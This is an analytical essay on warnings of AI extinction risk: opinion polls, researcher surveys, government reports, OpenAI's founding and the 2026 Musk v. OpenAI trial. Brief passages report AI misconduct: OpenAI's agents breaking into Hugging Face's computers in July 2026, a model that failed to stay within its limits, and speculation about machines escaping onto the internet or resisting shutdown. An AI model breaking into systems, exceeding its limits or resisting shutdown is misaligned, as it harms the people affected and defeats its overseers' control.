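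The second explanation fits the 12% who feared extinction, but many people had probably never thought about the subject until an interviewer raised it. Most did not realise that Google Search or Facebook's photo tagging used AI. Someone who has just read a definition of HLMI can estimate when it will arrive without having considered what life would be like afterwards.

In a small test, GovAI's survey also gave some respondents a message about AI's threat to humanity. According to GovAI's *Executive summary*, the message made no difference to the policies they preferred. More than eight in ten respondents agreed that AI and robots "require careful management", but most people would probably say the same of any powerful technology.

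In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Monmouth repeated its question about human existence and found that the balance had reversed, with a majority now worried (Monmouth University Poll, 2023). More recent polls are harder to compare because their questions differ. YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026) asked people how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked how great the risk of extinction was (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports how many of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction was likely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the highest figure, for concern about a possible threat to human survival.

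| Date | Source | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2015 | Monmouth University Poll | Worried that AI could threaten human existence | 44% |
| January 2023 | Monmouth University Poll | The same | 55% |
| April 2023 | YouGov, in AI Impacts | Concerned about AI causing human extinction | 46% |
| March 2025 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 37% |
| June 2025 | YouGov | The same | 43% |
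| March–April 2026 | YouGov | The same | 45% |
| May–June 2026 | Jain | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
| October 2026 | The Pulse of NH | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

YouGov's figures are the best guide to the trend since 2023, and they show almost no net change. Quinnipiac's much higher figure may reflect the alarming news of that September or just how the pollsters worded the question. It is also compatible with the 33% in the ABC poll, because people can be concerned about a risk they don't consider high.

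The belief that machines will out-think people may have weakened. In an April 2023 YouGov poll listed by AI Impacts, 6% of Americans said AI was already more intelligent than people and 57% thought it was likely to become so. In spring 2026, the figures were 10% and 44%, according to YouGov. People also expected little change over the next ten years. About 34% thought AI was already better than professionals at creating software, and 37% thought it would be in a decade. Perhaps people find AI less mysterious after watching it make mistakes.

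Few people vote on their fears of AI. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. The title of Jain's piece attributes this to not caring, which seems unfair. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but few of them think either party would handle AI better than the other. Someone who worries about extinction but sees no candidate likely to prevent it may reasonably vote on another issue, such as the cost of rent.

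### Researchers

Researchers had begun discussing the danger before the executives did. In 2009 Horvitz and the computer scientist Bart Selman led a panel on the long-term future of AI for the field's main American society. Its members met at Asilomar in California. They were mostly sceptical of an intelligence explosion but wanted more research on keeping complex systems predictable. The *New York Times* reported the meeting on its front page.

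The Future of Life Institute held a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in early January 2015. It invited several dozen people from universities and industry, including Musk, Bostrom, Stuart Russell and the founders of DeepMind, and kept journalists out so everyone could speak freely. About a week later it published an open letter that eventually drew more than 8,000 signatures.

The letter is short and mild. The signatories wrote that AI might help end disease and poverty, and that researchers should study how to avoid its pitfalls because it could do so much good. They recommended more work on making AI reliable and beneficial, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not mention extinction, call for a pause or propose any law.

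An attached document listed research topics, starting with jobs, privacy, autonomous weapons and who should pay when a driverless car crashes. It then divided the technical work into four problems:

- *Verification*: checking that engineers have built a system correctly.
- *Validity*: checking that a correctly built system does not have unwanted effects.
- *Security*: preventing outsiders from tampering with it.
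- *Control*: making sure that people can still correct a system after it has started to go wrong.

The document discussed superintelligence only as one long-term possibility among these subjects.

The press made the letter sound more alarming than it was. The BBC's headline was "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", although the experts had asked for more research. The *Daily Mail* said Hawking and Musk had signed a letter "warning of a robot uprising". The signatures are also poor evidence that researchers believed the warning, because the letter was moderate enough for people on both sides to sign. Horvitz and Yann LeCun both did, although neither shared Musk's fears. This broad appeal made the letter useful for raising support for safety research.

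Within days, Musk promised the institute $10 million for research. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July 2015 the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 of them, with some help from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Researchers at Berkeley and Oxford received grants to study how machines could learn what people want by watching them. Other recipients worked on systems that explain their decisions, on human control of weapons and on the economic effects of automation. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy under Bostrom. The total was a lot of money for a field that Bostrom had thought employed about six people full time, but it was less than 2% of what Google had reportedly paid for DeepMind.

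Horvitz and his wife endowed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University, which is supposed to produce a report every five years. Horvitz's 2014 proposal for the study included the possible loss of control of AI systems as a subject. The first panel, 17 specialists led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016. They examined eight areas of life in a typical North American city, including transport, health care and entertainment. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", and thought machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future.

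This was a fair response to the newspapers, but it did little to answer the executives, most of whom had not called the danger imminent. The panel looked only as far ahead as 2030, so it could dismiss an imminent threat without taking a position on the executives' claim.

A survey from the same year better reflects the views of the wider field. Katja Grace and colleagues received replies from 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. According to GovAI, the respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an average 27% chance of being extremely good for humanity and a 9% chance of being extremely bad, possibly to the point of extinction. GovAI put these answers and the American public's on the same scale, from −2 for the worst outcome to 2 for the best. The researchers averaged 0.08 and the public −0.17, a smaller gap than the two groups' reputations suggest.

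Grace and her colleagues also showed the researchers Russell's argument that a highly capable machine with a badly specified goal could be dangerous. About 70% thought it raised at least a moderately important problem, but more than 60% thought working on that problem at the time was less valuable than working on others in the field. The second view is similar to Andrew Ng's remark about Mars, though most of the researchers took the problem more seriously than he did. Only about one in five of the researchers invited replied, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

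In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference, also at Asilomar. Participants drafted principles for AI research and kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. One is that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because there is no consensus on them. Anyone who agreed to this could still doubt that superintelligence was coming, but could not dismiss the idea as absurd. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers later signed the principles.

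Researchers remain divided. In 2023 Grace and another group of colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (late 2025), describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers and concludes that they are not especially concerned. The surveys do not necessarily conflict, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 or 10% may still spend more time worrying about false information.

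### Governments

On 12 October 2016 the White House and the British House of Commons both published reports on AI, and *Wired* released an interview with Barack Obama about it. Obama said he had told his national security team "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry about hostile people using AI to break into computer systems, such as those controlling nuclear weapons. Joichi Ito of the MIT Media Lab, who took part in the interview, said that general AI would need a dozen or two breakthroughs, which people could watch for, and Obama joked that someone should stay close to the power cord.

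In the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a committee of officials agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. They concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". They argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. They wanted it to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and fund research into more distant ones.

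This is a sensible argument for research, since work on making today's systems reliable may well help with later ones, but it is a weaker argument for regulation. Altman and Musk wanted regulators to have the power to inspect and halt companies' work. Protecting privacy doesn't require such powers, and a government that waits until it needs them may take years to pass the law. The officials partly allowed for this by recommending that the government monitor progress towards more general AI and that companies report when important milestones were near.

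Government money went mainly into making AI more capable. The same report put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015, more than 150 times what the Future of Life Institute gave out that July.

In London, the Commons Science and Technology Committee thought it was too soon to regulate the whole field but wanted scrutiny of its ethical and legal effects to begin at once. It recommended a permanent commission on AI and complained that the government had no strategy for robotics. *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, a more detailed report by a House of Lords committee, followed in April 2018. The committee was mostly concerned with jobs, data, education and the risk that a few large companies would control the technology. It also thought general laws on AI would be inappropriate at that stage. It proposed five principles for an ethical code, the last being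 that AI should never have the autonomous power "to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". Ten days later the government announced a deal with industry worth nearly £1 billion to help the British AI business grow.

Members of the European Parliament briefly came closer to the executives' view. A May 2016 draft resolution on robotics said AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades, which could threaten human control of AI and even the survival of the species. The version the parliament adopted in February 2017 kept only the possibility that AI would surpass human intellect "in the long-term".

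Elected politicians were no keener to act on the warning when they heard it in person. When Musk addressed the state governors in July 2017, Doug Ducey of Arizona said he still didn't understand what regulation Musk wanted beyond slowing down. A few months earlier, Steven Mnuchin, the US treasury secretary, had said that the loss of jobs to AI was "not even on our radar screen" and was 50 to 100 years away. China's government took AI far more seriously, but as an opportunity, and a few days after Musk's speech it published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

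Governments paid much more attention after ChatGPT. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United Kingdom and the United States set up institutes to test such models, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 required the makers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce large-scale risks. By September 2026, President Donald Trump had called the warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH, and had met technology leaders at the White House, where he said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. The Los Angeles Times reports that he opposes slowing down because he fears China would get ahead, although the heads of some companies building the most advanced systems are now asking for time to let regulation catch up.

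## Whether the people who warned deserved to be believed

Trump called the warnings a hoax, which accused the people who gave them of dishonesty and not just error. Critics had made milder accusations since 2014. Some thought the speakers knew too little about AI for their opinions to count. Others suspected that the speakers gained from frightening people, or doubted that anyone who believed in the danger would found an AI company.

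### What they knew

The sociologist Vassilis Galanos has made the fullest case for doubting that the people who warned knew enough about AI. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) describes "expanding experts", people with real authority in one field who get a hearing in another where their knowledge is doubtful. Galanos compiled a chronology of public statements from 2014 to 2018 that presented AI as an existential threat, then traced their influence on government documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. He found that AI experts were largely missing from the debate and recommended that governments include them.

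Most of the speakers were not known for work on AI. Hawking studied black holes, and Musk built cars and rockets. Gates and Wozniak knew computers well but had not made their names building systems that learn. Their fame mattered because, as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out, people who don't understand how AI works have to rely partly on cues from prominent figures. Wozniak relied on such cues when he signed the 2023 pause letter.

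The claim about policy is weaker. On 24 May 2016 British members of parliament questioned the director of a robotics centre and Stephen Muggleton, who represented the main American society of AI researchers, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016). The committee also had written evidence from the Royal Society and from the institutes that worried about extinction. Politicians had certainly heard the warning, but they adopted little of it in the White House report and the European Parliament's final resolution.

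Specialists also made the same argument as the celebrities. Stuart Russell co-wrote Hawking's article, which *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) dates to April 2014, when an early version appeared online. That was two months before Musk talked about the *Terminator* on CNBC. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number one risk for this century". Geoffrey Hinton, whose team won the 2012 ImageNet contest, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos examines how Hinton's public role helped change the debate.

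Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng are not outsiders either, and they disagree with Hinton, so credentials cannot settle the matter. It is also unclear which credentials count. *Against Conflating Expertise*, a forum post, argues that building AI and foreseeing its effects on society take different skills, and suggests that a historian such as Yuval Noah Harari may be better at the second. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, has complained that American officials defer too much to technical experts, which is nearly the opposite of Galanos's complaint.

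*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. An outsider who has read Bostrom carefully may be better placed to judge his reasoning than a specialist who has never encountered it. But a specialist who thinks the whole subject is misconceived has little reason to learn its vocabulary.

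Specialists also have reasons to exaggerate. For the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 of them in Britain. They said hype could harm their research, because people came to hope for or fear more than researchers could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate their promises slightly to get funding.

How much a speaker's expertise matters depends on what the speaker asks people to accept. Anyone can check whether an indifferent machine would have a reason to resist being switched off, and the reasoning is equally sound whether Russell or Musk gives it. But anyone who accepted Musk's 2014 estimate of five years had to trust his judgement of a field in which he had no training. Galanos's objection is a good reason to discount the executives' timetables, but it doesn't weaken Bostrom's argument.

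### What they stood to gain

Most of the early speakers did not have an AI company to promote. It is reasonable to be suspicious when an AI company says its product could end civilisation, because it is also telling customers and investors that the product is powerful. But Hawking had nothing to sell and said much the same as Musk. Altman ran Y Combinator when he wrote his essay, and making drivers afraid of computers was unlikely to help Tesla sell more self-steering cars.

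The suspicion has more force after OpenAI was founded. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would hold back the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce spam and false news. The decision received worldwide coverage, although the program could barely summarise an article. OpenAI released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Either caution or a desire for publicity could explain these decisions, so the episode does not show which motivated OpenAI. The stated fear was also about people misusing a narrow ability, not about a machine out-thinking them.

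The second charge is that warnings keep regulators away. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI executives with the cigarette manufacturers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). The manufacturers responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophes to make present harms look small and to suggest that only the makers of AI can control it.

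Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. The pause letter appeared in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and none of the executives who signed it paused. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence statement about extinction in a speech, and seconds later praised voluntary rules that companies had accepted in the United States. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the act. He produces no document in which an executive describes such a plan, and thinks the executives are more likely to have each noticed how well the message worked than to have agreed on it in secret.

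Whatever its role in 2023, a wish to distract officials from the AI Act cannot explain why Musk and Altman spoke up in 2014 and 2015, because the European Commission did not propose the act until 2021. Kayser-Bril himself writes that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks, so the earlier warnings look like a poor way to distract officials. This omission also seems to conflict with Galanos's claim that the warnings influenced policy, though both could be true if officials discussed superintelligence and then set it aside.

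There is better evidence that OpenAI wanted weaker rules than Altman's speeches implied. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023, while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation, that the company had lobbied European officials the year before to keep general models such as GPT-3 out of the EU AI Act's "high risk" category. But Altman wanted strict rules for systems much more powerful than GPT-3, and a company can sincerely fear those while resisting paperwork for the product it sells today. The lobbying shows that OpenAI protected its business, but that doesn't mean Altman invented the danger.

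Some critics focus less on the speakers' motives than on the effects of their language. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, examined 31 texts, most of them published in the year after ChatGPT appeared. They classed 13 as enthusiastic about AI, 10 as catastrophist, and the rest as mixed or critical. They object to descriptions of AI as something that develops by itself and may escape, because such descriptions hide the people who build it. If a program rejects a woman's job application because of her sex, the people who wrote the program and those who chose to use it have power over her.

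Garibay-Petersen and her or his colleagues' economic criticism comes closer to motive.

They argue that the catastrophists want regulation for threats to human existence while neglecting more specific problems, such as who loses work, and that constant talk of urgency leaves citizens reacting to a technology they might have shaped. Those would be bad effects, but a sincere speaker could produce them. The texts also come mostly from 2023, so they are poor evidence about the warnings of the 2010s.

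The last charge, that the speakers wanted to seem important, is almost impossible to test, since anyone who warns of a great danger becomes more important if people listen. But Galanos shows how small the circle was. Bostrom founded an institute at Oxford, belonged to another at Cambridge, and sat on the scientific advisory boards of Tallinn's Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, whose largest grant went to a centre under him. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people, although any very small field would have similar overlaps.

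### How OpenAI began

The founders' private emails, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, are better evidence of what they believed than their interviews. On 25 May 2015, three months after his essay, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he said, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world, and promised to support all regulation. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

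In June Altman emailed Musk to propose that the laboratory should try to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement", and that five people should govern it, including Musk, Gates and himself. "Agree on all," Musk replied. The emails were private, so they are strong evidence that the fear was not only for show. The evidence is imperfect because Altman wanted help from Musk, who was rich, and knew what Musk feared.

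OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit that would try to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its founders wrote that human-level AI could do enormous good, and equally great damage if people built or used it badly. Musk and Altman were co-chairs. The backers pledged $1 billion, a figure Musk had urged because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He eventually gave about $38 million.

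Altman had wanted to get ahead of Google from his first email, but the announcement did not mention this. Musk did not insist on a pure charity. He had proposed including a for-profit entity even before the announcement, according to *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026).

By 2017 the founders had realised they needed far more money for computers, and they argued about who would control a company able to raise it. Altman later testified that Musk had once demanded a 90% stake and had always wanted a majority, according to Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026). When the others asked what would happen to that control after his death, Musk said it might pass to his children. Altman called this a "hair-raising moment", according to Gold and Delouya's *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon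 Musk left OpenAI* (2026).

In September 2017, OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman emailed the organization's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, with doubts about both men's motives. They reminded Musk that he feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create a dictatorship with AGI, and said it was therefore a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. They asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, and whether AGI was "truly [his] primary motivation".

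Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Legum (2026) notes in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* that he cited a conflict with Tesla, which was developing its own AI. OpenAI's lawyer said he left because he had failed to get control, and Altman suggested that Musk had lost confidence in the project. All three explanations may be true, since Musk had also wanted Tesla to absorb OpenAI. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and took money from Microsoft.

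Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, and the pause letter he signed is dated 22 March. The letter called for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. xAI had no such system, so a pause would have given it time to catch up. The timing is suspicious, but Musk had already asked for a regulator with the power to halt everyone. He did so in July 2017, when he was still co-chair of OpenAI, which would have had to stop too.

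Elon Musk kept warning people after he had a rival product to sell. *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, quotes him as putting the chance of "annihilation" at 20% in February 2025. The same month, his company xAI led a group of investors in a bid to take over OpenAI.

### The trial of 2026

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, claiming they had taken his donations for a charity and then turned the charity into a business. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The jury therefore heard about the founders' fears mainly in passing.

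Musk testified that he had long held "extreme concerns" about AI and had wanted a counterweight to Google. With the jury out of the room, the judge said that Musk was building a company in exactly the same field despite these risks. Delouya and colleagues report that when his lawyer Steven Molo said "we could all die", she replied that plenty of people would not want to leave humanity's future to Musk.

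Russell testified as an expert witness for Musk, at $5,000 an hour. He told the court that whichever company developed AGI first would gain a large and growing lead, and that the winner-take-all struggle to develop it was a threat to humanity. His fee calls for some caution, but he had been warning about superhuman machines for twelve years, and his testimony was not very flattering to Musk, who was competing in that struggle.

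Other testimony suggested that both men could be impatient with caution. Musk once called a young OpenAI employee a "jackass" for challenging him over AI safety at a company meeting, according to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI’s biggest breakup*. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, now runs a competing company, but she testified under oath that Altman had told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. When asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

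On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the jury thought he knew by 2021 about the conduct he complained of. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Gulf News' *Statute of limitations* (2026) states that the jurors did not decide whether his claims had merit.

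Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", which the jury had not been asked to decide. In a post quoted in CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, Musk correctly said that the court had not ruled on the merits. But he added that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", which the court had not found either. His lawyers said they would appeal.

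The finding about 2021 is weak evidence about why Musk sued. If he knew then what OpenAI was doing and sued only after founding a competitor, rivalry was probably part of the reason. AP's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026) notes that he asked for the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, but a payment that large would have crippled the business side. None of this shows whether he was really afraid in 2014.

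### Building what they feared

A person who calls something the greatest threat to humanity may still try to build it, because they think someone will build it regardless and would rather get there first. Altman reasoned this way in his first email to Musk, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) records that Musk has explained his own part in the race similarly. Good, who had no company to promote, had also wanted the machine built early.

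The argument is coherent, but it works only under certain conditions. Let *q* be the chance of catastrophe if a rival builds the first superhuman machine, *p* the chance if the newcomer does, and *r* the newcomer's chance of being first. Let *d* be the extra danger from having one more competitor, which leaves everyone less time for safety. Joining the race reduces the total risk only if

*r*(*q* − *p*) > *d*.

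Suppose a founder puts *q* at 20%, *p* at 15% and *r* at 10%. Joining then lowers the risk by half a percentage point. But if his arrival makes the others hurry enough to add one percentage point, he has increased the overall risk by his own figures. Nobody can measure these quantities, and a founder has good reason to overestimate his own carefulness and his chance of winning.

The extra danger was probably not small. OpenAI set out to counter Google, and the success of ChatGPT made Google hurry its own chatbot to market. Several of OpenAI's researchers left to found Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted to be more careful, and Tallinn led the first large investment in it. Musk then founded xAI to compete with all of them. Each founder could say that the race was going to happen anyway, but each new company made it a little more likely.

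Founding an AI company is therefore weak evidence for or against the founder's belief in the danger. Someone might do it out of fear or to gain money or power, and the emails suggest that OpenAI's founders had mixed motives from the start. A better test is whether founders support rules that would bind everyone, because someone who builds AI only because rivals will build it anyway should welcome rules that stop the rivals too. In August 2024 Musk backed a Californian bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models, possibly including his own company xAI, take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill, saying that such rules should come from the federal government, and the governor vetoed it.

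In September 2026 Sam Altman and Elon Musk both spoke in favour of slowing down, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the pace of progress. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too, while Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman's promise was more specific than Musk's statement, which did not commit xAI to anything. By the end of the month OpenAI had also shelved a planned release after safety tests, Reuters reported. Giving up a product costs money, so it is better evidence of concern than a speech, though OpenAI was reacting to a model that had already failed to stay within its limits.

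## How soon: forecasts of the 2010s against the record to 2026

OpenAI's founders may have been sincere about the danger but wrong about when it would arrive. All the AI systems of the 2010s were narrow, so examining them could not settle how soon machines would out-think people, and the debate was mostly about what experts believed. Three surveys supplied many of the figures, and their results differed less than their publicity suggested.

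### Müller and Bostrom's survey

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a questionnaire emailed to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) because many experts resist the phrase "human-level intelligence". HLMI meant a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Each person named the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that no disaster interrupted science. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

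| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

People who had just attended a conference on AGI sent 42% of the replies behind the overall figure of 2040, and few people attend such a conference if they think the subject is hopeless. More than two-thirds of all the replies came from conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. Coefficient Giving (formerly the Open Philanthropy Project) considers the most cited authors the only group in the early surveys without serious selection problems. Only 29 of them answered, and their figure was 2050, just ten years later than the overall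 one.

The audience and the question can affect the answers much more, as an earlier poll shows. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, organisers asked when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 voters, 41% said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is a much higher standard than doing most professions, and the audience included veterans who had seen earlier promises fail.

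Müller and Bostrom also asked how long after HLMI machines would greatly surpass every person in most professions. The median respondent saw a 10% chance of this within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. The most cited authors gave 5% and 50%. A typical respondent therefore expected superintelligence by about 2070, but thought a sudden leap unlikely.

The respondents were less accurate about the method. When asked which kinds of research would contribute most, 48% ticked cognitive science, 40% artificial neural networks and 36% large datasets. About a third ticked the option for methods not yet discovered.

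### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, which Paul Allen had founded, and he thought Bostrom was relying on the wrong people. In March 2016 the main American society of AI researchers sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who hold the title for long and important work in the field. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) lists the answers of the 80 who replied:

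- in the next 10 years: none
- in the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. In *MIT Technology Review* that September, he concluded that the experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the most cited authors who answered them saw at least a 15% chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. Russell had taken part in Etzioni's poll and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni was counting one of the best-known people to warn of the danger as someone who saw none. Dafoe and Russell added that if people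 dismissed dangers because they were decades away, they should ignore climate change too.

They also argued that the two surveys agreed. Most of Müller and Bostrom's respondents put even a 50% chance of human-level machines more than 25 years away, so most would presumably have told Etzioni that superintelligence was more than 25 years away too. His categories don't distinguish someone who sees a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2041 from someone who doesn't expect it until the year 3000, because both should tick "more than 25 years".

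Dafoe and Russell were right about the threat, but the poll is useful evidence about timing. Of 80 distinguished researchers, 74 did not expect superintelligence before 2041. In his reply on 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and said "time will tell" about the remaining differences.

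Some people who gave the warning expected a longer wait than their critics did. Two of them wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that they expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to start early because they thought making such machines safe would take several decades.

### Grace's survey and the effect of wording

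*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, the largest of the decade. It set a stricter standard, defining high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined answers gave a 10% chance of reaching it by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061.

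A smaller group estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer was 122 years. This is inconsistent with the 45-year forecast for HLMI. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports further oddities:

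- Researchers who were asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years. Others, asked for the chance of HLMI in 40 years, gave a median of 30%.
- The median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 10%, but for the automation of all occupations it was 0.01%, a thousand times lower.
- More than half of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about the date, although the answers varied enormously.

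People who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. It is hard to say which answer reflects what they believed, and many may not have had a settled belief.

Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while those who had taken it in North America gave 74. Forecasts did not clearly differ by seniority or number of citations. If knowledge of the field were driving the forecasts, one would expect them to vary with seniority and citations rather than with where researchers had studied.

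In 2019 another team resurveyed some of the same people. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, these respondents' combined date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved from 2062 to 2076. OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020.

The surveys are therefore poor evidence that high-level machine intelligence will arrive in any particular year, but they do suggest that most researchers of the 2010s thought it possible this century and that few expected it within ten years.

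### Dates from individuals

Musk's comment on Edge put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. It disappeared within minutes. Benson (2014) covered it for the news agency UPI on 16 November, in *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reports that his spokespeople confirmed the comment was genuine, and that he had meant to email it privately to the site's founder, John Brockman. Because Musk was not writing for the public, the comment is good evidence of what he believed.

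He said he was not talking about narrow AI, whose dangers would have been easier to predict. He wrote that only people in direct contact with groups like DeepMind could know how fast the field was moving, at a pace "close to exponential". In the longer text that Business Insider printed, he added that the leading companies thought they could keep bad superintelligences from escaping into the internet, but he said this "remains to be seen".

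Five years later, in November 2019, OpenAI released a program that could barely summarise an article. By November 2024, after ten years, general language models existed and criminals were using them for fraud, but no such system had caused anything like the disaster Musk seems to have had in mind. OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, twenty months after his later deadline. His defenders could argue that he was predicting when the risk would arise, not when a disaster would happen, but it is hard to see what could have proved that prediction wrong.

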